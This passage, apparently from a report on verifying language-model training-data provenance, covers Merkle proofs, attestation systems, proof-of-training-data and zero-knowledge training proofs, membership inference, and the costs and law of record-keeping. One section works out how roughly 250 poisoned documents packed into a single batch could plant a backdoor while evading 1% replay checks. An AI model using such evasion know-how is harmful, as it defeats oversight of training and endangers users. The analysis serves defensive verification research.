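The cluster also affects what the developer may do with the text. If the newspaper blocked AI crawlers but the scraper didn't, a developer who checked only the scraper's surviving copy would conclude that it had permission to use the text. A cautious developer could apply the strictest terms in the cluster, but this would sometimes exclude text unnecessarily, for instance when a site that blocks crawlers has reposted a public-domain document.

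Removal requests should cover the whole cluster too. If the developer deletes only the scraper's copy from its crawl data and later rebuilds the corpus, the pipeline will keep one of the other eleven copies.

Some pipelines also cut repeated passages out of the surviving documents. The record must then include the position of each cut, or the software version and inputs required to repeat the step.

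### Text that a model rewrote

If a model turns the newspaper's flood report into question-and-answer exercises, they may not share a single sentence with it. Searching for matching text will probably not lead back to the newspaper, so the pipeline has to record the link when it generates the exercises. The record should include the hash of every document in the prompt, the instructions, the model's name and version, the sampling settings and the hash of the output. The lineage table needs a row for each pair of source and output, because one article may produce twenty exercises and a single exercise may draw on three articles.

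An auditor usually can't check these links by repeating the step. Models generate text partly at random, and parallel hardware can produce different text even with the same random seed. A developer who uses another company's model over the internet may have no weights to hash, and Cesarano and Monperrus warn that providers can replace such models without notice. The auditor could instead sample pairs and judge whether each output plausibly came from its stated source. That would catch badly wrong links but could easily miss that a second source was omitted.

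It is also hard to tell which details in the rewritten text came from the article and which came from the model's own training data. A model rewriting a short report on a flood might add details from another newspaper's coverage that it was trained on. The lineage table should therefore link to the rewriting model's provenance record, if it has one.

These links are most useful when a source turns out to be bad, since planted false claims often survive rewriting. A developer who finds a poisoned page can use a lineage table to list every text a model derived from it. The developer can do the same for the newspaper's article if the newspaper asks for its removal, although the law may not require removing a text that keeps only the facts.

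### Proving that a document is in the corpus, or isn't

A developer may want to answer the newspaper's questions without publishing the corpus. If it has published the root of a Merkle tree built from the documents, it can prove that any one of them is included. For a corpus of 10 billion documents, the tree needs 34 levels of hashing, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion and 2³⁴ about 17.2 billion. The developer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, s₁ to s₃₄, and the newspaper computes

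h₀ = SHA-256(document)

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ followed by sᵢ), for i = 1 to 34

with the order inside the brackets reversed wherever the neighbour is on the left. If h₃₄ equals the published root, the document is in the tree. At 32 bytes each, the 34 hashes come to 1,088 bytes.

Proving that a document is absent from an unsorted tree would mean revealing the hash of every document. If the developer sorts the documents by hash before building the tree, two short proofs are enough. Suppose, using small numbers, that the newspaper's document has the hash 500. The developer proves that 498 and 503 are in the tree, in adjacent positions. In a sorted tree, 500 would have to be between them, so it is absent. The two proofs need at most 68 neighbouring hashes, or 2,176 bytes.

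This works only if the whole tree is sorted. A dishonest developer could put 500 in the wrong place and then give a convincing proof that it was missing. An independent auditor would have to check the order once, which means reading 320 gigabytes of hashes but none of the text.

Inclusion and absence proofs both depend on exact bytes. If the newspaper's copy of an article has a curly apostrophe where the corpus has a straight one, the developer can't prove that the newspaper's version is included. Worse, the developer can give a valid proof that it is absent, even though the corpus contains the same article with one character changed. This would happen constantly, because extraction changes far more than apostrophes.

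Developers could make the proofs more useful by publishing their extraction software and settings, so the newspaper could process its own page in the same way. They could also build extra trees from web addresses and from individual paragraphs. With a paragraph tree, the newspaper could still find most of the flood report after the pipeline had cut a caption, but it could not find a rewritten version.

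The date of the root matters too. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests putting dataset hashes in a transparency log before training begins. The entry should name the training run, or a developer could log several roots and later pick the most convenient one. It should contain no personal data, because log entries can't be removed.

### Taking the record out of the developer's hands

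SLSA Level 3 isolation would make it hard for a rogue employee or an outside attacker to forge these records, but it wouldn't stop a company that controls both the pipeline and the signing platform from doing so. According to its specification, SLSA has no solution for malicious producers of closed-source software.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a system developed at Intel Labs, uses a trusted execution environment to make forgery harder. A client program hashes every file that enters or leaves a processing step. The step runs inside the trusted environment, which measures the hardware and software and limits the operator's access. The client then signs a record with a key generated in that environment. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, which creates a chain back to the first dataset. The system stores the records as C2PA manifests in an extended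 version of Sigstore's log. A verifier checks the signatures and file hashes, then the hardware and software, and finally the chain, as far back as its policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning BERT (a small language model) and a reranker (which sorts search results by relevance). In preliminary tests, it added less than 8% overhead to training. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about pretraining because most large models train on GPUs, which the prototype's protected environment doesn't cover. The researchers also leave training across many machines to future work. Neither test included a crawl or deduplication. The approach may suit extraction and rule-based filtering better than large training runs, because ordinary processors can do that work and each machine can process its own files independently.

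*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) uses a neutral platform to run the training, rather than trusted hardware, because such hardware is expensive, tends to lock users in and has a history of security flaws. Developers upload their data, model and settings, and the platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record and a bill of materials. Developers can't run their own code, since it might tamper with the record. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

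Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That is 3% of the shortest training time and 0.2% of the longest. The timing tests varied training time but not dataset size. Dataset size matters more for a corpus because hashing requires reading all of it. At a gigabyte per second, one processor would take about 12 hours to hash 44 terabytes, though many processors could share the work.

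Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the recorded files, but acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass. The prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks. It also covers only the training step, so it would record the hash of a finished corpus but not how the developer made it. Leading AI companies seem unlikely to hand their data and training methods to an outside platform. More realistically, an independent body might use it to run published cleaning code on a public crawl and sign a result that many developers could start from.

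Developers could assemble much of this from existing tools. In a conference talk, Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, described a working pipeline that combined open tools for lineage, hardware attestation and signing, and could detect stages that were unverified or out of order.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also hosts SLSA, has a signing scheme for finished models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software lists the model's files with a hash for each, and the developer signs the list. NVIDIA already signs the models it releases on its hub. Users can check that the model they downloaded is the one the signer released, but they learn nothing about its training data.

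When OpenSSF (2025) released the specification, it listed training data sources among the details it wanted to add. In OpenSSF's July podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, the head of its AI working group, still described dataset signatures and provenance statements as future work. Signing datasets should be fairly easy, because the software treats a model as a folder of files and could treat a dataset the same way.

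Recording a whole pipeline is harder. The current format allows one claim per file, so a model with a long history could need tens of extra files. Maruseac's group has proposed putting each claim on a separate line of one file, but he points out that someone could delete a line. This would be a serious weakness in a provenance record, since the deleted line could be the one that recorded a pirated source. If each claim included the hash of the one before it, as in *Atlas*, a deletion from the middle of the chain would be obvious.

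### When the first entry is false

Suppose a contractor downloads ten thousand novels from a pirate library and sells them to a developer with a record stating that the publishers licensed them. The developer hashes the delivery and correctly signs every later step. All the hashes match, and an auditor who reruns the filters gets identical results. The record is complete and unaltered, but it gives a false origin for the novels. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns that an attestation should not count as proof of anything beyond the specific properties it covers.

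SLSA's model defines a source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed, and it doesn't trace provenance any further back. This suits a software repository, where programmers write and review the code, but not a crawl, because nobody at the AI company wrote the pages and hardly anyone there has read them.

For web pages, the first entry depends on the honesty of whoever runs the crawler. HTTPS lets the operator check that a page came from the right server, but it normally leaves no signature that would prove this to anyone else. The operator could invent a page or edit a saved robots.txt file, then sign the result. Comparing the entry with a capture from Common Crawl or the Wayback Machine would expose some forgeries, but only if the other crawler visited at around the same time.

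Purchased data is easier to check, because the rights holder is usually a company the developer can contact. Before paying for the novels, the developer could ask each publisher to sign a list of the titles and file hashes it had licensed to the contractor. A contractor selling pirated copies would have no such list.

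## Checking that a model was trained on the declared data

A developer could leave pirated novels out of a corpus, sign an accurate record of the rest, and then add the novels back when training starts. The signature covers only the dataset, so it doesn't show what the model was trained on. Developers can also sign a statement about the training run, as Tan and colleagues propose, and include the finished model's hash so that nobody can attach the statement to a different model. Others still have to trust the developer that the statement is true.

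A dishonest developer might hide data it used, such as pirated books, or declare data it never used, such as text it licensed but left out of training. Hidden data is harder to detect because nobody outside the company knows what to look for.

### The proof-of-training-data problem

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, gave this problem a formal definition. A prover (the developer) has trained a model on a dataset D\* and must convince a verifier, such as a regulator, of what the dataset was. The prover hands over a training transcript, which consists of the declared dataset D in the order of training, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. A valid protocol must satisfy two conditions:

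Pr(verifier accepts, if D = D\*) ≥ 1 − δ₁

Pr(verifier rejects, if D ≠ D\*) ≥ 1 − δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are small error rates. The rejection condition must hold against any cheating that is computationally feasible, however expensive. An older idea, proof of learning, had to stop only cheats that cost less than honest training, and *SciCheck* (2026) notes that attackers have managed to construct false logs for less than that.

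An auditor could retrain the model from the transcript and compare the results, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Rounding differences between GPUs also make the results differ even when the developer is honest. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reduced this second problem in *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (2024). They control the rounding so that an auditor can reproduce the developer's run, and both sides store their weights in a Merkle tree. If the final models differ, a binary search finds the step where they diverged, which takes about 20 comparisons for a run of a million steps. The search takes little computation, but the auditor must first repeat the full training run.

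Every practical method is therefore a shortcut, and Choi and colleagues concede that a low-compute check will almost certainly miss a falsely declared dataset that differs from the true one in only a few documents.

### Testing what a model has just read

Language models briefly overfit to text they have just trained on, so they predict it better than similar text they haven't seen. Choi and colleagues measure this for a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

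M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where the loss is higher when the model predicts worse. If the transcript is honest, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model reads the passage and then slowly decline.

The researchers found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. It also appeared in the public Pythia models, where it was clearer at a billion parameters than at 70 million. The effect seems to weaken near the end of training, when each update changes the model less. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

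The test exposed several kinds of false transcript. When the researchers joined the checkpoints of two separate runs, the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the text in the earlier part. Checkpoints made by averaging two real ones showed no jump. The test could also distinguish honest training from a run that skipped as little as 5% of the data between two checkpoints.

A determined developer might instead look for a different dataset that fits the real checkpoints. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character then gives a completely different order, which would no longer match the checkpoints. Developers could use the document hashes in a good provenance record for this.

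The verifier can't test whether a model remembers text that the verifier doesn't know about, so it needs another way to detect undeclared additions. The best is to retrain a suspicious segment. In the experiments, adding 50% more web text or 5% of computer code to one segment caused an unusually large change in the weights, which identified the segment to retrain, and retraining confirmed the addition. But smaller additions in a few segments would go undetected. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are two of the main reasons for wanting a record of the data's origin.

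The method also requires the developer to trust the verifier with its data and weights, and the verifier needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the training data during training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. For training, it would show that the declared procedure, applied to one committed dataset and one set of starting weights, produces exactly these final weights. If the starting weights are random and the proof covers every step, the model can't have been trained on an undeclared document, which none of the methods that need less computation can guarantee.

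*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The developer rewrites the computation as equations over whole numbers modulo a prime, and commits to the values that appear in them. Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, where each result is a long sum of products. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms needs only 30. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the developer answers with a simple polynomial. To escape detection, a false answer would have to agree with the true one at a point the developer couldn't predict, which is extremely unlikely. For functions that are awkward to express as equations, the developer proves that each input and output appears as a pair in a table fixed in advance.

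Checking a proof usually takes seconds at most, but producing one takes a lot of computation. GPUs get their speed from 8- and 16-bit arithmetic, while some proof systems use 256-bit numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a seven-billion-parameter model, this means allocating about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

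*zkDL* (2023) reports proving an update to a small network in under a second. Of two later systems, Kaizen proves full training steps for image networks, and VeriLoRA proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which changes only a small adapter added to the model. The times below come from different hardware and proof methods, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| System | Model | Time to prove one training step |
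|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters, adapter only | 122 to 249 seconds |

VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. If pretraining had the same ratio, proving a $100 million run would cost about $100 billion. The true ratio would probably be higher, because pretraining changes every weight.

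Even a complete proof doesn't establish that the committed dataset is authentic. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that this assurance has to come from elsewhere, such as a trusted source or a further proof. A proof would therefore be much more useful alongside a provenance record that refers to the same Merkle root. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which auditors can request calculations on the committed data. For example, a newspaper could ask how many documents came from its domain and get a proven answer without seeing the corpus.

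### What zkLLMPoT proves

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving how well a finished large language model predicts some text. The system doesn't prove how the developer trained the model, although its name suggests that it does. First, the auditor chooses a measure, usually the loss, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test text only after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer then returns the model's score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

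This avoids proving any training steps, so the computation needed doesn't depend on how long training lasts. For a 512-token text, Liang and colleagues give proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, with verification in under half a second. They calculated these totals from measurements of the main operations on synthetic inputs, so a complete proof of a real model might take longer.

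A good score on medical text shows that the model predicts such text well, but not which data it learned from. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of provenance. The certificate could still support other tests. For example, an unusually low loss on an article is weak evidence that the model trained on it. Companies that offer a model only over the internet often don't reveal the loss, but with zkLLMPoT they could provide it in a form that outsiders can trust.

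### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every training step with little overhead and repeats a random few. For each step, the software adds a signed entry to a chain of hashes. The entry contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the step, the optimiser's state (the running averages that guide each update) and the batch of data. The software records the result before deciding at random whether to replay the step, so the developer can't know in advance which steps will be checked and perform only those honestly.

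Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the software first compresses them into a sketch. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q that has far fewer columns:

sketch = θQ

If Q has *l* columns, altering a row of θ without changing the sketch requires altering at least *l* + 1 weights in that row. For rows of 4,096 weights and a Q with 41 columns, the minimum is 42 weights. Tampering therefore either changes the sketch or affects enough weights to give a replay some chance of finding it. Liu and Sharma also tried to optimise a model to evade the sketch, but could not change its behaviour much on chosen texts without detection.

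The batch fingerprints include a hash for every run of tokens of a chosen length. A newspaper could use them to check whether a passage appeared in the declared training data without seeing the rest of the data. As with Merkle proofs, a small edit to the passage would make the search miss it.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of steps replayed, training the largest model on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The developer's own machines run the replays, so the verifier only has to check the chain. This is a big practical advantage over Choi and colleagues' method, because the verifier needs neither the corpus nor a cluster of GPUs.

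The weak point is the attestor, a small program that holds the signing keys and runs on the developer's computer. Liu and Sharma obfuscate it and assume that the developer can't extract the keys, copy the program or change what it does. This is a strong assumption, because the developer has full control of the machine and plenty of time. They tested the attestor's security by giving an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a record. The agent failed, but they acknowledge that this was not a professional audit. The attestor could instead prove its own steps cryptographically, which would be safer but slower, or run in a trusted execution environment.

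The guarantee also requires the verifier to register each run in advance. Otherwise, a developer could repeat a dishonest run until the random checks happened to miss the cheating. The verifier also needs the starting weights, because a developer could begin an honest run from a model already trained on pirated books. Deriving the starting weights from a public random seed would solve this for pretraining.

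### Hiding data in a single step

Suppose a verifier relies on spot checks alone, replaying each step with probability *p*, and a replay always exposes an altered step. If the developer alters *k* steps, the chance that all of them escape is

(1 − p)ᵏ

| Altered steps | Chance of escape, 1% replayed | Chance of escape, 10% replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
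| 300 | 5% | Practically zero |

Whether these odds are good enough depends on how much data the developer wants to hide. Spot checks are quite good at finding a large pirated library. Ten thousand novels of about 130,000 tokens each come to 1.3 billion tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, they would fill 325 steps even if packed as tightly as possible, and the developer's chance of escaping detection would be under 4%. Mixing the novels with declared text would spread them over more steps and make detection more likely.

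Spot checks that replay randomly chosen training steps are bad at finding poisoned data. In experiments, about 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant a backdoor. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would fill only a sixteenth of a single 4-million-token batch. A developer, or an employee with access to the training cluster, could put them all in one step, and a verifier who replayed 1% of the steps would miss it 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding that step, the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run, which takes almost as much compute as retraining the model.

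Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of altered data in the amounts that poisoning requires. However, their insertion tests spread the altered data evenly across the run, which gives the random checks many chances to find it. The tests don't cover a developer who puts all the altered data in one batch. Such a backdoor might not last, because later training on clean text can weaken it. To limit this, an attacker could choose one of the final batches, although updates are usually smaller by then.

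The example concerns a developer who declares one batch and trains on another. Replays can't detect poison that was already in the declared corpus.

### Tests from outside the company

An author usually has no access to the training transcript and can only query the finished model. The simplest approach, membership inference, tests whether the model predicts a particular text suspiciously well. It works badly for pretraining data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that one document among billions leaves only a faint signal, and that near-copies make it harder to tell whether the model was trained on that document. A model may have learned an article from quotations on other sites without training on the original. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites an earlier theoretical result that the method's accuracy falls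 towards that of random guessing as the training set grows.

Dataset inference combines the weak signals from many texts. Suppose that training on an article improves the model's score on it by only a twentieth of the normal variation between articles. A guess about any single article would be right about 51% of the time. But if a newspaper compared 10,000 published articles with 10,000 similar ones that no crawler could have reached, the difference in average scores would be

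0.05 × √(10,000 / 2) ≈ 3.5 standard errors

If the articles were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 5,000 tries.

The comparison articles have to be similar, which is hard to arrange. A newspaper that compared its 2023 articles with its 2026 ones might only discover that the model has more information about 2023. Researchers have begun to build tests that control for such differences, including the benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Unpublished drafts from the same period might make a better comparison, if editing hadn't changed their style.

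The best recent results are fairly good. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) tested whole datasets against 11 base models, using only text the models produced. The method identified the training data in 116 of 129 cases and raised a false alarm in 9 of 179 cases where the model had not been trained on the dataset. At a similar false-alarm rate, earlier methods with the same access identified at most 51 of the 129. The new method also worked on eight models that had gone through further training, identifying 81 of 90 datasets with 8 false alarms in 128 cases.

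A false-alarm rate of 5% is acceptable for deciding whom to investigate, but too high for a final judgment. A publisher who tested 20 models that weren't trained on its text would expect one false alarm. The errors were also concentrated in certain kinds of text. Six of the nine false alarms on base models involved the same collection of patents, and most of the missed datasets were collections of scientific papers. Publishers of formulaic or technical writing would therefore need to measure the error rate on their own kind of text before relying on the test.

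Another problem is that the method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* can fail if the model was trained on fewer than half of the texts being tested. The paper treats this case as outside the scope of dataset inference, but ordinary filtering could easily cause it. The filtering rules for *Olmo 3* kept only about 15% of the initial documents, so an honest developer's filters might remove most of a newspaper's archive and make the remainder hard to detect.

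Data owners can plant markers in their text. A newspaper could generate 1,000 random sentences, publish one and keep the other 999 secret. A model that wasn't trained on the published sentence would have a one in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability of the thousand. This solves the comparison problem, because the only systematic difference between the sentences is that one was online. But a model is unlikely to memorize a sentence that appears once in its training data, and deduplication removes sentences repeated across thousands of pages. Quality filters may also reject text that looks random. The test works best when the company reveals the probabilities its model assigns to text, and it can't detect training on text crawled before the owner added the marker.

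None of these outside tests can show that a model wasn't trained on a particular text. If a test finds nothing, the developer may have left the text out, or the model may have retained too little of it to detect.

### Showing that it works at frontier scale

The largest model that Liu and Sharma tested had two billion parameters and ran on two GPUs. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 16,000 GPUs. A convincing demonstration would need a run of at least that size, with a hidden insertion confined to one batch and outside experts trying to defeat the attestor. It should test whether the verifier finds the insertion and whether the backdoor survives to the end of training.

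Replays would also have to match exactly on a large cluster. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that forcing GPUs to give identical results slowed a seven-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. Some ways of splitting a larger model across GPUs are harder to make repeatable. For one common method, the available settings for making it repeatable reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

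The same paper proposes a design for frontier models that combines spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer publishes Merkle roots for the dataset and starting weights, then for selected intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network cables independently record what the machines send one another, so the developer can't invent a training run. A verifier later picks steps at random, and the developer proves that sampled calculations within them were correct. If 1% of the results in a matrix were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would miss all of them about once in 10²⁰ tries. The researchers estimate that this design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years.

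These are projections, and the researchers list 13 unsolved problems. One, they say, is that nobody has proved backpropagation, which calculates how to change the weights, in a network of a million parameters or more. That seems too pessimistic, since zkDL and Kaizen have both done it for about ten million, though not in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs normally use. The design also excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. Both are important in current frontier models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is more cautious about zero-knowledge proofs and keeps them as a fallback in case they mature. It also uses network recordings and random sampling, but runs the checks on isolated computers.

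Both designs still check only a sample of training steps, so an altered batch could escape detection unless the verifier happened to choose that step. If someone discovered a backdoor a year after release, the verifier could go back and test every step in the period when it first appeared, but only if the developer had kept enough records to repeat those steps. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving them at every step of a million-step run would require about 810 petabytes. Saving occasional checkpoints and replaying the steps between them would take far less space, but the developer would also need to keep the exact data in the exact order.

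## What provenance tracking costs and who can afford it

Tracking where training data came from requires storage, computation and the labour of establishing rights. The developer also gives up data whose origin is unknown or whose owner objects, and takes on legal risk by keeping written records. Storage and computation are cheap. A basic provenance record for a large model's training data would fit on a hard drive, whereas saving the model's weights after every training step would take petabytes. The labour, lost data and legal risk can each be very large or close to zero, depending on how the developer acquired its data and how strict it is about permission.

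### Storage and computation

Suppose a corpus contains 10 billion documents. Two hundred bytes per document is enough for a typical web address, the capture time, a licence code, and pointers to the saved robots.txt file and the original response.

| Item | Bytes per document | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 200 | 2 terabytes |
| One SHA-256 hash | 32 | 320 gigabytes |
| 112 fuzzy fingerprints of 8 bytes (optional) | 896 | 9 terabytes |

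The metadata and hashes together take up about 5% as much space as FineWeb's 44 terabytes of text. A developer who keeps the fuzzy fingerprints from deduplication can later search for near-copies of an author's work without processing the whole corpus again.

Storing the same metadata and hash for the 143.5 billion exact copies removed from *CuraWeb* would take about 33 terabytes. Compression would reduce this because many of the addresses begin with the same domain.

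A developer who only wants a record also needs little computation. One processor can hash 44 terabytes in about half a day. Stronger evidence requires more computation. *Atlas* added less than 8% to training time in its tests, and *Training Witnesses* added up to 19%. Only cryptographic proofs of every training step would require far more computation than the training itself.

### The labour of establishing rights

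The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public domain and openly licensed text, shows how much work it takes to establish permission. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI led the project with several universities and companies, and its announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*, says curation took two years.

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, and only from sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. They therefore rejected some well-known collections, including OpenAlex, a research-paper catalogue with unreliable licence information. They also avoided text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether a developer can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

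For web pages, the researchers searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. Many notices covered only a photograph on the page, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything. If each check took 15 minutes, one person would need about six weeks to check 1,000 domains and about 125 years to check a million.

The labour is more manageable when one decision covers many documents. The team chose just over 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and obtained transcripts of 1.1 million videos, or roughly 550 per channel.

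Asking owners for permission is slower still. *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues that for small web publishers the cost of negotiating a licence may exceed the fee. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), even Meta found it harder than expected to license books from several publishers, and turned to pirate libraries instead.

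### Models trained on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the Common Pile, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. Comma v0.1-1T beat older models of the same size and training length, such as Llama 1 7B, on more than half of the tests. It did especially well on academic knowledge and code, but worse on tests of everyday common sense. The researchers suggest this is because the Common Pile has few personal blogs, hobby sites and tutorials.

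The second model was competitive with Llama 2 7B, but the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both on most tests. Its longer training makes the comparison a poor measure of the effect of licensing, but it does show that a developer limited to openly licensed text runs out of fresh data much sooner.

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, offer a fairer comparison by training models on nine datasets and varying only the data. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, those trained on the Common Pile mixture beat those trained on Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection, but not those trained on the best filtered web datasets.

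A third permissively licensed dataset, described in *MixtureVitae* (2025), came close to FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. Its advantage came almost entirely from two of the 11 tests, where the instruction-style text it contains seems to help. FineWeb-Edu led 0.64 to 0.59 on the other nine. *MixtureVitae* also includes synthetic text and what its makers call "risk-mitigated" text, so it is less strict about permission than the Common Pile.

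A newer model, TinyComma 1.8B, was trained on about 170 billion tokens of the Common Pile. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), it scored higher than other openly licensed models of its size, but lower than the Comma models and the models that the paper classes as legally risky.

The loss of data is probably worse in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (2025) assembled 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, only about 1% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, a Swiss model.

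### Apertus and the cost of respecting opt-outs

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used a looser standard in *Apertus*, removing text whose owners had objected to AI crawling and keeping the rest. They took the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text, downloaded each site's robots.txt file in January 2025 where one was available, and removed all text from sites that blocked AI crawlers, even pages crawled as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. A program can do most of this work, so it is far cheaper than finding out who owns each page.

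The result was two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on text in 1,811 languages. The table compares the larger one with other models before fine-tuning:

| Model | General language (average of 6 tests) | Factual knowledge (average of 7 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

Apertus matched Llama on general language but fell well behind on factual knowledge. Opt-outs probably explain little of the gap, since they removed so little text. Other differences may also contribute: about 40% of Apertus's training data was in languages other than English, and the models differ in architecture and training.

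Some of the same researchers tested the effect of opt-outs directly in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025). They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one from all of FineWeb-Edu and the other from the 92% that remained after opt-outs. The filtered model averaged 42.8% on ten general tests and the unfiltered one 42.5%. Without one of those tests, the unfiltered model would have led by 0.3 points, so neither model was clearly better. Removing another 1,158 news publishers from the data made no clear difference either.

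The researchers did find losses in specialised knowledge. Models did worse on medical facts when trained without text from major biomedical publishers, and worse at resisting false claims written to mislead them. The experiments were also small, and more sites may have opted out since January 2025.

Models lose little knowledge when developers honor opt-outs, partly because some of the objectors' writing stays in the training data. The share of documents with a 50-word overlap with New York Times articles fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles. Removing those copies too would better respect the newspaper's wishes, but the model might lose more knowledge.

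### The legal risk of keeping records

A detailed record can help a copyright holder win a lawsuit by making piracy much easier to prove. US courts can ordinarily award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, so a developer that pirated 10,000 novels could owe between $7.5 million and $300 million.

Some companies seem to have responded by keeping poor records. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) quotes a 2023 finding that many companies don't document their training data "even internally", for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted work. This evidence is second-hand and fairly old, but the incentive remains.

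Keeping no record also carries legal risk. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that courts have made assumptions against AI companies when it was unclear which training data was copyrighted. A developer that bought or licensed its data may therefore save money by keeping a record.

### The dispute over AB 412

Much of the argument about small developers has concerned AB 412, a California bill that Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. EFF opposed it from early on. In *California's A.B. 412*, Mullin (2025) called the bill an "impossible standard" that could crush startups and strengthen the largest AI companies.

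The version of 28 May 2026 would have required developers to document every registered work they knew they had used, and to make reasonable efforts to identify any other registered works they had used and who owned them. In a letter about that version, EFF (2026) objected that nobody can run a mass automated search of US copyright registrations. An owner might also register a work after the search, and one photograph on Flickr may be registered while another isn't. In a separate post, EFF argued that large companies would hire lawyers and compliance teams, but many small developers couldn't afford to.

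Transparency Coalition.AI, a group that supported the bill, replied that matching content by fingerprint is decades old and that documentation is a by-product of basic data engineering. Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different tasks. Saving the address, time and hash of every download is routine, but working out which of 10 billion documents are registered is close to impossible because the pages usually don't include that information.

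Lawmakers largely accepted this objection. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as amended in June 2026, no longer required developers to identify works in advance. Owners would send the registration numbers of their works, and the developer would have 30 days to search its data for exact or substantially similar copies. An owner who received no answer would have to give the developer 30 days to fix the problem before suing for $1,000 per day of delay, or actual damages if higher.

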